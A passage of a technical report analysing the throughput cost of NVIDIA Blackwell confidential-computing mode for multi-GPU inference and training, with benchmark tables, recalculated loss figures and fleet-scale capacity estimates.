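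Tan and colleagues question whether the CPU's encryption hardware can keep up, because a typical server has two CPUs and eight GPUs. At 55 GB per second for each GPU, each CPU would have to encrypt 220 GB per second in one direction. Server CPUs already encrypt memory traffic at similar rates. The processors in the TDX study each had up to 307 GB per second of memory bandwidth. The rate is therefore achievable in principle, but there are no published measurements with GPUs.

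TDISP needs support from the CPU, the GPU, the drivers and the operating system. Confidential.ai reported in June 2026 that this support was not yet shipping for its B200 system, and Yin and Wang also describe TDISP as missing from mainstream software. Until that support ships, operators depend on changes to their serving programs.

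## Encrypted links between GPUs when serving large models

When a model runs on several GPUs, the GPUs must exchange results at every step, and Blackwell encrypts that traffic too. CC mode then reduces bandwidth, adds a fixed delay to each exchange, and disables a switch feature that speeds up exchanges. Published throughput losses for models on four or eight Blackwell GPUs range from zero to 57%, and the serving software again accounts for more of that range than the encryption does.

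### What the GPUs exchange

Tensor parallelism splits each layer across the GPUs, so each GPU computes part of the layer's result. An all-reduce adds the parts and gives every GPU the total. According to Verma and Drean, this happens twice per layer, once after attention and once after the feed-forward block. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, so it needs 160 all-reduces for every decode step.

GPUs exchange data over NVLink and through switch chips called NVSwitches. On Hopper, where this traffic is unencrypted, NVIDIA assigns all eight GPUs in a server to a single confidential virtual machine, as Nertney and Mandakolathur explain. On Blackwell, one virtual machine can have up to eight GPUs. Dedicated circuits encrypt their NVLink traffic at close to full link speed, according to a reply to *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* on NVIDIA's developer forum.

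The protection still has a gap. Software on the host configures the switches, and Yin and Wang point out that the customer can't verify this configuration remotely.

### Bandwidth and delay on the links

Confidential.ai's paper, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured the links between four B200s.

| Measurement on four B200s | CC mode off | CC mode on | Change |
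|---|---|---|---|
| Reads by the GPU's copy engines | 9,170 GB/s | 8,070 GB/s | −12% |
| Writes by the copy engines | 9,292 GB/s | 8,278 GB/s | −11% |
| Reads by the GPU's computing units | 9,388 GB/s | 7,693 GB/s | −18% |
| Writes by the computing units | 8,591 GB/s | 7,017 GB/s | −18% |
| All-reduce | 185 GB/s | 156 GB/s | −16% |
| All-to-all exchange | 149 GB/s | 130 GB/s | −13% |
| Delay of a small write | 3.7 µs | 14.5 µs | 3.9 times as long |

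The paper reports a 10% loss for both all-reduce and all-to-all, but the losses calculated from its bandwidth figures are 16% for all-reduce and 13% for all-to-all. These corrected percentages don't support the paper's conclusion that the operations hide part of the encryption overhead.

The figures in the first four rows are too high for a single link. A Blackwell GPU can send about 900 GB per second over NVLink, so these figures are probably totals over the 12 sender-receiver pairs, or about 760 GB per second for each pair. The all-reduce rate is much lower. If it is an average over many message sizes, some of the 16% comes from the fixed delay rather than lower bandwidth.

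Verma and Drean found similar bandwidth losses, 11% on the B300 and 6% on the H200. The H200's links are unencrypted, so encryption may cause only about half of the B300's loss.

The fixed delay has even less to do with encryption. For messages of up to 1 MB, CC mode added 10 to 15 µs to each exchange on the B300 and 9 to 13 µs on the H200. Verma and Drean attribute the delay to setup work in NVIDIA's firmware, which they can't inspect. The user who posted *Inter-GPU Latency on B200 Higher Than on Hopper* reports that a tuned 8-byte all-reduce takes about 3 µs on eight B200s, apparently without CC mode. The added delay would make that all-reduce take four to six times as long.

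A rough estimate for Llama 3 70B on eight GPUs shows when each cost matters. Each all-reduce combines 16 KB for every token the model is processing. NVIDIA's formula implies that each GPU sends 1.75 times the size of the combined result when using a ring, a common method in which each GPU passes data to the next. The table assumes that the GPUs exchange data at 760 GB per second normally and 12% slower in CC mode, and that they do no other work during exchanges.

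| Phase | Size of one all-reduce | Added by lower bandwidth, 160 all-reduces | Added by fixed delay, 160 all-reduces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode, 32 requests | 0.5 MB | 0.03 ms | 1.6–2.4 ms |
| Prefill, 8,192 tokens | 134 MB | 7 ms | 1.6–2.4 ms |

For decode, the lower bandwidth has a negligible effect, but the fixed delay could double the step time. Eight GPUs, each with 8 TB per second of memory bandwidth, need only 1.8 ms to read the weights and cache for this step. In practice, well-adapted software seems to avoid most of this delay.

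### The loss of multicast

NVSwitches can also do some of the work of an all-reduce. With multicast, a GPU sends its data once and the switch delivers it to all the others. The switches can also add up the partial results. According to NVIDIA, a ring all-reduce across N GPUs takes 2N − 2 communication steps, or 14 for eight GPUs, while a method based on multicast takes two and can reduce the delay by up to a factor of three.

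A switch can add numbers from different GPUs only if it can read them. On Hopper, the switches are inside the trusted part of the system and handle unencrypted data. On Blackwell, they are outside it, so CC mode turns multicast off. Verma and Drean note that this makes Blackwell more secure than Hopper but slower at all-reduces. Turning multicast off has little effect when each GPU sends different data to every other GPU, as when a mixture-of-experts model sends tokens to their experts, because multicast does little to speed up these exchanges.

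When multicast is unavailable, software can also lose optimizations that depend on it. For example, SGLang has a function that combines an all-reduce with the normalization step after it, and its workspace required multicast. In CC mode, SGLang fell back to slower separate functions until NVIDIA changed the workspace to ordinary shared GPU memory.

None of these groups measured how much losing multicast alone reduces a server's throughput. NVIDIA's communication library uses in-switch all-reduce by default where the hardware supports it (NVIDIA). The 16% loss for all-reduce may therefore include the effect of losing multicast, which would explain why it is higher than the 13% loss for all-to-all.

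### MiniMax-M2.7 on eight GPUs

Confidential.ai's main multi-GPU test used MiniMax-M2.7, a mixture-of-experts model that activates 6 billion of its 229 billion weights per token. The model ran on eight B200s with tensor parallelism and SGLang's fixes for CC mode. Both servers overlapped CPU and GPU work and used CUDA graphs for decode and parts of prefill.

With one request at a time, the server without CC mode produced 172.7 tokens per second, or one every 5.8 ms. A model with 50 layers needs 100 all-reduces per token. If each all-reduce took 10 µs longer, each token would take 1 ms longer and throughput would fall by 15%. But the server with CC mode was 2.4% faster, a difference close to the noise of about two percentage points.

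So the delay that Verma and Drean measured doesn't seem to apply to every all-reduce in a well-adapted server. The delay is similar to the 12 µs that CC mode adds to a kernel launch on one B200, and a CUDA graph avoids most launches. SGLang also uses its own all-reduce function here instead of the one in NVIDIA's library. This result suggests that software can avoid much of the delay, although Verma and Drean expect it to be hard to reduce in software.

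The loss depended strongly on the length of the answers. With 32 requests at a time and 1,024-token prompts, it fell from 14.4% for 256-token answers to 1.1% for 2,048-token answers. The last column of the table converts the throughput figures into the extra server time per request:

extra time = answer length × (1 / throughput with CC mode − 1 / throughput without it)

| Prompt tokens | Answer tokens | Throughput loss | Extra server time per request |
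|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 256 | 14.4% | 25 ms |
| 1,024 | 512 | 10.1% | 25 ms |
| 1,024 | 1,024 | 7.0% | 30 ms |
| 1,024 | 2,048 | 1.1% | 9 ms |
| 1,024 | 2,048 (repeated runs) | 2.8–3.6% | 23–30 ms |
| 4,096 | 1,024 | 3.9% | 17 ms |
| 32,768 (16 requests) | 2,048 | −0.4% | None |

Most of these results come from single runs. Confidential.ai repeated only the test with 2,048-token answers, in two sessions with five runs per server. The two results, 3.6% and 2.8%, are more reliable than the 1.1% from the single run.

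CC mode added about 25 ms per request whether the answer was short or long, so it barely slowed decode. Confidential.ai similarly attributes most of the overhead to the encrypted all-reduce during prefill, which happens once per request, so a longer answer spreads the overhead over more tokens.

The explanation is probably right about prefill but wrong about the amount of encrypted traffic. A prompt four times as long sends four times as much data through all-reduces, yet CC mode added no more time. If the extra time grew in proportion to prompt length, it would reach 0.8 seconds for 32,768 tokens and reduce throughput by about 31%, but throughput did not fall in the test.

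Lower bandwidth also has too small an effect to explain the slowdown. With 256-token answers, CC mode increased the running time by 17%. An all-reduce takes 19% longer at 156 GB per second than at 185, so lower bandwidth could account for the whole increase only if the GPUs spent 90% of their time on all-reduces.

A fixed delay per request fits the figures better. Kernel launches may cause it, since the prefill graphs covered only parts of the work. In an eight-GPU group, CC mode adds roughly 27 µs to each launch, so about 900 launches per request would add 25 ms. Confidential.ai found that GPUs were busier in CC mode in some of the slower tests, and takes this as a sign that they were encrypting traffic. Late launches could also make GPUs look busier. A GPU waiting for a launch is idle, but the other seven wait for it inside the all-reduce, and their wait counts as busy time. The measurements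 don't establish the cause, so software might still reduce a loss that Confidential.ai describes as a hardware limit.

The same 25 ms also roughly predicts how the loss changes with the number of requests. These tests used 1,024-token prompts and 2,048-token answers.

| Simultaneous requests | Measured loss | Loss predicted from 25 ms per request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.4% | 0.2% |
| 8 | −0.4% | 1.1% |
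| 16 | 3.4% | 2.0% |
| 32 | 4.8% | 3.0% |
| 64 | 5.4% | 4.8% |
| 128 | 5.4% | 6.9% |

A busier server spends less time on each request, so a fixed 25 ms takes up a larger share of that time. By contrast, a fixed delay at every decode step matters less under load. NVIDIA's own eight-GPU platform lost a similar amount, 1.0% to 7.5%, with another mixture-of-experts model.

### Four GPUs instead of eight

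Confidential.ai also ran MiniMax-M2.7 on four GPUs, where the loss in the repeated test was 1.5%, about half the loss on eight. The paper attributes this to less encrypted traffic, because each all-reduce involves half as many GPUs. In a ring all-reduce, however, each GPU sends 1.5 times the size of the result when there are four GPUs, only 14% less than when there are eight. The number of communication steps falls further, from 14 to 6.

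With 256-token answers, the four-GPU server lost 15%, about as much as the eight-GPU server. So the four-GPU server's advantage is clear only in the repeated test with long answers.

The choice between four and eight GPUs matters far more for total throughput than for encryption overhead. In the repeated tests with 32 requests, the four-GPU confidential server produced 96% to 97% as many tokens per second as the eight-GPU one. An operator with eight GPUs and enough requests could therefore run two copies of the model, each on four GPUs, and nearly double the total output. MiniMax uses few weights per token, so this result may not hold for a model that needs more computation per token. A larger model may also not fit on four GPUs.

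### Splitting the model for long prompts

Operators can also avoid many all-reduces by having each GPU compute attention for its own requests and spreading only the experts over the GPUs. The GPUs then exchange tokens to reach the right experts but don't have to combine partial attention results. Confidential.ai compared this layout with one in which pairs of GPUs split the attention calculation, using 32 requests and 256-token answers in each test.

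| Prompt tokens | MiniMax-M2.7, attention split over two GPUs | Qwen3.5-397B, attention not split |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 9.0% (23 ms per request) | 11.1% (37 ms) |
| 8,000 | 12.6% (41 ms) | 8.3% (34 ms) |
| 16,000 | 11.4% (47 ms) | 2.2% (15 ms) |
| 32,000 | 14.5% (96 ms) | 1.9% (25 ms) |

With split attention, the extra time per request grew fourfold as prompts became eight times as long. Without it, the extra time didn't grow, so the relative loss shrank as requests took longer. The paper concludes that operators who serve long prompts should avoid splitting attention.

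The comparison isn't controlled, because the two tests used different models, different weight precision, and different numbers of GPUs (four and eight). Both had overlap and prefill graphs turned off, which raises the losses and makes launches more important. Servers commonly process a long prompt in pieces, each with its own launches, so launches could account for some of the growth in the MiniMax column.

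The traffic explanation also fits the Qwen column poorly. The data sent to the experts grow with the prompt too, yet the extra time stayed about the same. With split attention, an extra 96 ms would have reduced throughput by about 5% in the earlier 32,768-token test on eight GPUs, but throughput did not fall. Avoiding split attention is sensible for long prompts, but it is worth testing on the actual model, especially with prefill graphs on.

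The paper also states that CC mode adds almost no overhead to pipeline parallelism, in which each GPU computes different layers and passes its results to the next. This split does involve far fewer exchanges between GPUs, but the paper reports no serving test of it.

### Why Tinfoil's losses are larger

Verma and Drean split Kimi K2.6 across four and then eight B300s, using unmodified vLLM. The table gives each layout's performance loss relative to the same layout without CC mode. The last column, calculated from their results, shows how much faster eight GPUs must be than four with CC mode off to still be faster with it on.

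| Simultaneous requests | Loss on four GPUs | Loss on eight GPUs | Speedup needed from eight GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 54% | 1.28 times |
| 4 | 36% | 57% | 1.49 times |
| 128 | 27% | 32% | 1.07 times |

Verma and Drean attribute the difference to the extra exchanges per token that a wider split needs. There are still two all-reduces per layer, but each ring all-reduce takes more steps. With eight GPUs, each GPU also has less work to do, so a fixed delay becomes a larger share of the total time.

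Shorter steps can explain the result for one request. If CC mode added the same delay to both layouts, the unprotected step would have to be 1.7 times as fast on eight GPUs as on four, which is plausible. For four requests, it would have to be 2.4 times as fast, which is a larger speedup than doubling the number of GPUs would normally give. The delay therefore probably grows with the number of GPUs, although single runs like these may be noisy.

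These losses are about ten times as high as those for MiniMax with SGLang's fixes, even though both groups used tensor parallelism on Blackwell. Most of the difference must come from the software, because encrypting the links reduces bandwidth by a similar share on both servers. Unmodified vLLM still had the launch and readback delays, and launches take about twice as long in a multi-GPU group on Blackwell as on a single GPU. A software cause is also consistent with the losses at low load, when steps are short. With few requests, Kimi's loss was at its highest, while MiniMax's was near zero.

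Verma and Drean also report an overhead of about 1% for TensorRT-LLM with larger models, which supports the same conclusion. Some of vLLM's loss may come from losing multicast, if the server without CC mode used it, but they didn't test this separately.

For capacity planning on fully loaded servers, Verma and Drean suggest assuming losses of about 14% on Hopper and 25% to 30% on Blackwell. They attribute the gap mainly to slower launches and the loss of multicast. They expect NVIDIA to fix the slower launches, but think the loss of multicast will last longer because the switches are outside the trusted part of the system.

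For services that need fast answers, they recommend two four-GPU copies of a model over one eight-GPU copy. This is good advice when the model fits on four GPUs, as the last column of the table shows. With four requests, an eight-GPU server that is 1.4 times as fast as a four-GPU server with CC mode off would be slower than the four-GPU server with CC mode on.

### Racks and links between servers

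Some laboratories serve models on racks of 72 GPUs connected by NVLink, but no measurements of CC mode at that scale appear to be public. NVIDIA promises "near-unencrypted performance" for its coming Vera Rubin racks but gives no figures. For existing racks with Blackwell GPUs, Super Protocol (2026), a confidential-computing company, lists an arrangement called Confidential Bare Metal, which has no confidential virtual machine. The customer therefore has to build and secure the whole software stack, including the host's operating system. Results from eight-GPU virtual machines may not apply to this arrangement.

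Losing multicast could matter more on a rack, where a ring all-reduce across 72 GPUs needs 142 communication steps, compared with two for the multicast method. Operators can avoid such wide all-reduces by splitting attention over fewer GPUs and spreading only the experts across the rack. It is unclear whether Vera Rubin supports multicast in CC mode.

Exchanges between GPUs may also take up a larger share of each step on the new hardware. According to VentureBeat, NVLink bandwidth per GPU doubles from 1.8 to 3.6 TB per second between the GB300 and Rubin racks, while HBM bandwidth rises 2.75-fold. Any fixed delay will also take up a larger share of each step, because the steps will be shorter.

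Traffic that leaves NVLink has a more serious problem. Confidential.ai explains that CC mode blocks GPUDirect RDMA, which otherwise lets a network card read GPU memory directly. Data must instead go from the GPU to its CPU, across the network to the other CPU, and then to the other GPU. Both CPU-GPU transfers use the slow encrypted path.

This affects services that run prefill and decode on separate servers, because they must move each request's KV cache between them. An 8,192-token request to Llama 3 70B has a 1.34 GB cache. Each CPU-GPU transfer takes 0.13 seconds if the cache moves through one GPU at each end at about 10 GB per second. The delay occurs once per request, and splitting the cache over eight GPUs would shorten it, but a busy prefill server could run out of link capacity. Confidential.ai didn't measure such a system. It expects TDISP to restore direct access once both the GPU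 and the network card support it.

Even within one server, GPUs need NVLink to exchange data quickly. Yin and Wang copied data between two B300s at 510 GB per second inside a confidential virtual machine, about 45 times as fast as between the CPU and a GPU. With NVLink turned off, NVIDIA's communication library fell back to ordinary network software and transferred data at only about 10 MB per second.

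## Multi-GPU training

A training step requires more arithmetic than a decode step, so fixed delays should matter less, but the GPUs must also exchange far more data. On real eight-GPU servers, CC mode reduced training throughput by 10% to 32%. In an earlier emulation, losses reached 99%, but the encryption was far slower than Blackwell's. No measurements of CC mode appear to be public for training across several servers, where the network can become the bottleneck.

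### What a training step sends between GPUs

In the forward pass of a training step, the model processes a batch of text and predicts each next token. The backward pass works from the prediction errors back through the layers and computes a gradient for each weight, which shows how to change that weight to reduce the error. An optimizer then updates the weights. According to Verma and Drean, the backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass.

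What the GPUs exchange depends on how the operator splits the work:

- With data parallelism, each GPU has a copy of the whole model and processes different text. The GPUs combine their gradients in an all-reduce so that every copy makes the same update.
- With tensor parallelism, the GPUs combine partial results within each layer, as they do in inference, but in both the forward and the backward pass.
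- With expert parallelism, the GPUs send tokens to the right experts and return the results, again in both passes.

Gradient traffic is the easiest to overlap with computation. The backward pass starts at the last layer, and no GPU needs the combined gradients until the update, so the GPUs can exchange the gradients of finished layers while they compute the rest. The amount of gradient data depends on model size, not batch size, so a larger batch leaves more computation time to exchange it.

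Tensor-parallel traffic is harder to overlap with computation because a layer can't start until the GPUs have combined the previous layer's results. It also grows with the number of tokens, so a larger batch doesn't reduce its share of the step time. The same is true of expert parallelism, although software can compute on one part of a batch while tokens from another part are in transit.

### An emulation of encrypted data parallelism

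Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied data-parallel training on H100s in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*. NVIDIA had not released drivers for training on several GPUs in one confidential virtual machine, so the researchers emulated the protection with GPU programs that encrypt and tag each outgoing message, and decrypt and check each incoming one.

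The tests covered two image-recognition networks (ResNet-50 and ResNet-101) and four language models (two sizes each of BERT and GPT-2). The table shows the time per training step with the emulated encryption as a multiple of the time without it.

| GPUs | Smallest slowdown | Largest slowdown | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.97 (ResNet-50) | 16.78 (GPT2-Large) | Not given |
| 4 | 3.29 (ResNet-50) | 42.36 (GPT2-Large) | 8.68 |
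| 8 | Not given | 81.8 (GPT2-XL) | 16 |

The reported maximum slowdown with four GPUs is 41.6x, for GPT2-XL, although GPT2-Large slowed slightly more. The average of 8.68x is probably a geometric mean, because the two GPT-2 results alone would bring the arithmetic mean over six models to 14x.

The slowdown comes from the number of separate messages. A ring all-reduce across n GPUs takes 2(n − 1) communication steps, and in each one a GPU encrypts one message and decrypts another. With k all-reduces per training step, each GPU therefore performs

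cryptographic operations per training step = 4 × k × (n − 1).

The study used PyTorch, which collects gradients in buckets and starts an all-reduce whenever a bucket is full. ResNet-50 needed 5 all-reduces per step and GPT2-XL needed 142, so on four GPUs the number of operations ranged from 60 to 1,704. Without encryption, these exchanges took at most 2.6% of GPT2-XL's step, because the GPUs did most of the communication in the background.

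GPT-2 also had little computation to overlap with the gradient exchanges, because the model left each GPU only enough memory to process one example at a time. A larger batch would have added computation without adding gradient traffic.

### Fewer and larger exchanges

As a remedy, Lee and colleagues increased the bucket size for GPT2-XL. A step took 145 transfers with the default of 44 MB, but only 9 with 430 MB. Each larger transfer added only 1.6 times as much encryption time, so the total encryption time fell by 90%. Doubling the bucket size from 430 MB saved only one more transfer and made each one much slower, which raised the total encryption time by half.

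Lee and colleagues report that GPT2-XL's step then took 1.62 times as long as without encryption on two GPUs, and 3.03 times as long on four. The four-GPU figure is doubtful because they also report that the change made the four-GPU run 7.31 times as fast, which would reduce a 41.6-fold slowdown to 5.7-fold, not 3.03-fold. The transfer count also doesn't fit well with the model's size, because nine transfers of 430 MB carry only 3.9 GB of its roughly 6 GB of gradients.

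The training step took 1.81 times as long with a tree all-reduce as with a ring. In a tree, the GPUs in the middle handle messages from several others.

Encryption slowed fully sharded data parallelism (FSDP) much less, lengthening GPT2-XL's training step by only 21% on two GPUs. FSDP divides the weights, gradients and optimizer data among the GPUs, which fetch weights from each other when needed. The lower overhead is more likely due to FSDP needing only five exchanges per step than to the exchanges being smaller. Lee and colleagues attribute it to smaller exchanges, but FSDP normally moves at least as much data in total as ordinary data parallelism.

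### Why Blackwell's encryption costs less

The emulated system doesn't match any GPU that NVIDIA sells. Hopper doesn't encrypt NVLink, so its customers get less protection than Lee and colleagues assumed but avoid this overhead. Blackwell has dedicated encryption circuits, which don't compete with training for the GPU as the emulation's encryption programs did.

The estimated delay per all-reduce is far smaller on a B300 than in the study. Unprotected steps in the study took at least 0.2 seconds, so a 41.6-fold slowdown means that encryption added at least 8 seconds to GPT2-XL's step, or 57 ms for each of its 142 all-reduces. On a B300, Verma and Drean measured a fixed delay of 10 to 15 µs per exchange, and slightly lower bandwidth would add about 12 µs for a 44 MB bucket. Together, these delays would add less than 4 ms over 142 all-reduces, under 2% of even the shortest unprotected step.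 This estimate leaves out slower kernel launches and the loss of multicast.

Lee and colleagues compared their emulation with real CC mode on a single H100, where it came within 16% for the image networks and 1.3% on average for the language models. A single GPU exchanges no gradients, so this test validates the emulated link to the CPU but not the gradient exchange between GPUs.

The advice to use fewer, larger exchanges still makes sense on Blackwell, where small exchanges also have a fixed delay. But the reported slowdowns are not a usable estimate for a Blackwell server.

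### Measurements on eight-GPU servers

Two groups published measurements on real hardware in 2026. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Confidential.ai trained two of its own models with Megatron, NVIDIA's library for training large models. Verma and Drean fine-tuned existing models with NeMo AutoModel, an NVIDIA program that runs models from the Hugging Face Transformers library. Some of their runs used LoRA, which needs fewer computing resources because it freezes the original weights and trains small additional matrices.

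Confidential.ai reports step times and Verma and Drean report throughput, so the table gives both.

| Who measured | GPUs | Model and method | Increase in step time | Throughput loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential.ai | Eight B200s | 41B dense, bf16, tensor parallelism | 13% | 12% |
| Confidential.ai | Eight B200s | 41B dense, FP8, tensor parallelism | 24% | 19% |
| Confidential.ai | Eight B200s | 43B mixture of experts, expert parallelism | 11% | 10% |
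| Verma and Drean | Eight H200s | Gemma 4 31B, full fine-tuning | 22% | 18% |
| Verma and Drean | Eight H200s | Gemma 4 31B, LoRA | 48% | 32% |
| Verma and Drean | Eight B300s | Llama 3.3 70B, full fine-tuning | 27% | 21% |
| Verma and Drean | Eight B300s | Llama 3.3 70B, LoRA | 42% | 30% |

Both groups turned on TDX together with CC mode. Verma and Drean ran each setting once and took the median speed, typically over 80 to 100 steps.

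The FP8 run was probably poorly tuned, so its result should be treated with caution. FP8 stores numbers in one byte instead of bf16's two, and Blackwell can process them up to twice as fast, yet without CC mode the FP8 step took 14.5 seconds and the bf16 step 13.95. The longer FP8 step also contradicts Confidential.ai's explanation for FP8's larger slowdown in CC mode, which is that communication takes up more of a shorter step. CC mode added 3.5 seconds to the FP8 step and 1.85 seconds to the bf16 step, although FP8 doesn't change the traffic between GPUs. Something else must have slowed the FP8 run in CC mode, perhaps the extra small operations that choose a scale for the 8-bit numbers.

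### Is encrypted traffic the cause?

Confidential.ai attributes the whole training slowdown to encrypted traffic between GPUs, but the link measurements in the same paper make that hard to believe. All-reduces take 19% longer in CC mode, so they could lengthen the bf16 step by 13% only if they took up about 70% of the step time with CC mode off. For the mixture-of-experts model, all-to-all exchanges would have to take up about three-quarters of that time.

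For the dense model this is barely possible. Each of its GPUs performed 627 trillion operations per second, about 28% of the 16-bit peak. At full speed, arithmetic would therefore have taken 28% of the step and left 72% for communication, but real matrix multiplications run below the peak, so less time was left. The link measurements used only four GPUs, and losing multicast may slow all-reduces more on eight. Without a breakdown of the step time, the share due to encryption is unknown.

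Verma and Drean's results give a stronger reason to look for causes other than NVLink encryption. Full fine-tuning lost 18% on H200s, whose links are unencrypted, and 21% on B300s, whose links are encrypted. The models differ, so the comparison is loose, but the H200 result shows that a loss of this size can occur without NVLink encryption.

The LoRA results also suggest that gradient traffic did not cause most of the slowdown. LoRA computes almost no gradients for the original weights, so the GPUs exchange far fewer gradients, yet it lost more performance than full fine-tuning on both systems.

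Verma and Drean attribute this to a roughly fixed overhead per step from launching GPU work, moving data to and from the CPU, and coordinating the GPUs. LoRA skips nearly all the weight-gradient computation, which is about half the arithmetic in the backward pass, so a LoRA step needs about two-thirds of the arithmetic of a full step. If CC mode adds the same time to both, Llama's losses imply that a LoRA step takes 63% as long as a full step, close to the expected two-thirds. Gemma's losses imply 46%, which is lower than expected from the arithmetic, but LoRA also reduces gradient exchanges and optimizer work. This calculation assumes that both methods processed the same amount of text per step.

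Kernel launches are a plausible part of the fixed overhead. The CPU normally queues kernels ahead of time, so a slow launch doesn't delay the GPU while it still has queued kernels to run. In an eight-GPU confidential group, a launch takes about 31 µs, so the CPU can start at most about 32,000 kernels per second on each GPU. If kernels run for less than 31 µs on average, the GPU runs out of work.

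This would also help explain why Confidential.ai's runs lost less speed with bf16. The reported speed implies that the dense model processed about 280,000 tokens in each 14-second step, so most kernels had plenty of work. Megatron also merges many small operations into larger ones. The Llama runs used a recipe for SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages, and may have had much less text per step. Nobody has run the same model in both frameworks, so it is unclear how much each difference contributes.

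Traffic to and from the CPU is small in comparison. At 4 bytes per token, 280,000 tokens of text take about 1 MB. Images are larger, and encrypting them on the CPU took 6% to 9% of ResNet's running time in the two-GPU emulation.

Saving the state of a run takes longer but happens rarely. At 14 bytes per weight for the weights and optimizer data, a 70B model has 980 GB to save, or about 122 GB per GPU. Confidential.ai measured 10.7 GB per second from GPU to CPU, so each save would take 11 seconds, or 0.3% of the time if the operator saves hourly. These figures agree with the small overhead in the TensorTEE simulation, which also kept encryption off the critical path.

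### Training across several servers

Large models train on thousands of GPUs across many servers. In an ordinary cluster, the servers' network cards use GPUDirect RDMA to access GPU memory directly. VMware recommends one network card for each GPU, on the same PCIe switch, and calls this critical for jobs that need more than one server.

CC mode rules out this arrangement. In its operations guide for confidential GPUs, NVIDIA (2025) lists GPUDirect RDMA among the unsupported features. Gradients have to take a longer route:

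1. The sending GPU encrypts the data and places them in a bounce buffer.
2. Its CPU decrypts them into the virtual machine's private memory.
3. The CPU encrypts them again for the network, which is outside the trusted part of the system, and sends them.
4. The receiving CPU decrypts them, encrypts them for its own GPU, and places them in another bounce buffer.
5. The receiving GPU decrypts them.

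Chrapek and colleagues report a limit of 3 GB per second for this route, compared with 40 GB per second without CC mode. They took both figures from an earlier study and did not test the route themselves. They also say that IPsec, a common way to encrypt network traffic, can add up to 90% overhead.

Better software might make the route several times as fast as 3 GB per second. Recent measurements of the CPU-GPU link in CC mode range from 3.5 to 15 GB per second, depending partly on the kind of host memory.

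### An estimate for 1,024 GPUs

No published training run shows how much this matters, but a simple example gives an idea. Suppose 128 servers of eight GPUs train a dense model with 70 billion weights on 4 million tokens per step. The operator uses tensor parallelism inside each server and data parallelism between servers. Each GPU performs 550 trillion operations per second, the rate that Confidential.ai measured in CC mode with bf16. The arithmetic then takes

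6 × 70 billion × 4 million / (1,024 × 550 trillion) = 3.0 seconds,

of which the backward pass takes 2.0 seconds.

Each GPU holds an eighth of the gradients, or 17.5 GB at two bytes per gradient. In a ring across 128 servers, it sends almost twice that, about 35 GB. The table assumes that the exchange can overlap with the whole backward pass and that data flow at full speed in both directions at once.

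| Network rate per GPU | Time for gradient exchange | Step time | Throughput loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 GB/s, direct | 0.9 s | 3.0 s | 0% |
| 10 GB/s, through the CPU | 3.5 s | 4.5 s | 33% |
| 3 GB/s, through the CPU | 11.6 s | 12.6 s | 76% |

These losses come on top of those inside each server. They would rise to 62% if the one CPU core that encrypts for each GPU had to split 10 GB per second between sending and receiving.

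An operator could avoid much of this. Hiding the exchange completely requires about 17.5 GB per second in each direction for each GPU. Yin and Wang copied data to a B300 at nearly twice that rate by using several processes, though they didn't test both directions together or include a network. For eight GPUs, the CPUs would also have to encrypt or decrypt 560 GB per second, counting both directions and separate encryption for the GPU link and the network. At 13.9 GB per second per core, that would fully occupy about 40 cores.

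Larger batches also help. With 16 million tokens per step, the backward pass takes 8 seconds, which is long enough to hide the exchange even at 10 GB per second, but a model may learn less from each token when batches are very large.

Pipeline parallelism would reduce the gradient traffic. If four servers each hold a quarter of the layers, each GPU has a quarter of the gradients and sends about 8.5 GB per step. At 10 GB per second, this takes 0.85 seconds. Even if none of this transfer overlaps with arithmetic, the loss compared with a direct network is 17%. The servers also pass activations to each other, but these are much smaller. The drawback is that some servers have to wait at the start and end of each batch, with or without encryption.

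Mixture-of-experts models could lose more throughput if their experts are on different servers. For example, a model might have 37 billion active weights and 60 expert layers, each of which sends every token to experts on four other servers. If each transfer is 16 KB, a GPU sends 15.7 MB for each token it trains on, counting both directions and both passes. The GPU's arithmetic takes 0.4 ms per token. The transfers take another 0.4 ms over a direct network but 1.6 ms at 10 GB per second. Throughput would fall by 60% without overlap and by 74% with perfect overlap, because transfers over the direct network would then finish during the arithmetic. Keeping the experts for each token within one NVLink group would avoid most of this traffic.

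### Separate servers for prefill and decode

Inference services that split prefill and decode send their KV caches over the same route, which may have enough capacity. Eight B200s running at half their peak 8-bit rate could process an 8,192-token prompt for Llama 3 70B in about 64 ms. Each prompt produces 1.34 GB of cache, so the server would have to send 21 GB per second, or 2.6 GB per second for each GPU.

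That is well within 10 GB per second per GPU and just within 3 GB per second per GPU. However, the serving software would have to spread each cache evenly over all eight links. If it sent everything through one GPU at 10 GB per second, the server could pass on less than half of the caches it produced.

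## Whether the overhead would block adoption at frontier scale

A laboratory that turns on protection gets less work out of the same chips. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* argues that most operators would leave protection off if it halved throughput. Frontier laboratories can remove the overhead more easily than most operators because they can rewrite their serving software. But they also need more chips and electricity than almost anyone else, so each percentage point of overhead costs them more.

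Most of the measured range of performance losses lies between 3% and 30%. A well-configured model on eight GPUs loses about 3%, training on a single server about 13%, and unmodified serving software on a busy eight-GPU server about 30%.

### Lost capacity on 100,000 GPUs

According to NVIDIA, OpenAI trained and served its GPT-6 Astra model on more than 100,000 Blackwell GPUs in Abilene, Texas, so a fleet of 100,000 is a realistic example. If protection reduces throughput by a fraction L, the operator can restore the original output with

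extra GPUs = 100,000 × L / (1 − L).

| Throughput loss | Extra GPUs | Racks of 72 GPUs | Extra power for GPUs | Length of a 100-day training run without extra GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 3,093 | 43 | 3.4 MW | 103 days |
| 13% | 14,943 | 208 | 16 MW | 115 days |
| 30% | 42,857 | 595 | 47 MW | 143 days |

The power column uses the 1,100 W per-GPU limit that NVIDIA set in its B300 test, and leaves out CPUs, networking and cooling. The table also assumes that every GPU loses the same share of throughput and that added GPUs are as productive as the existing ones.

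The last row is pessimistic for a laboratory that adapts its software. If it used 40,000 GPUs for training at a 13% loss and 60,000 for inference at a 3% loss, it would need about 7,800 more to make up the loss. That estimate is too low if training across servers loses much more than training on one server, which it might because the encrypted route between servers is slow.

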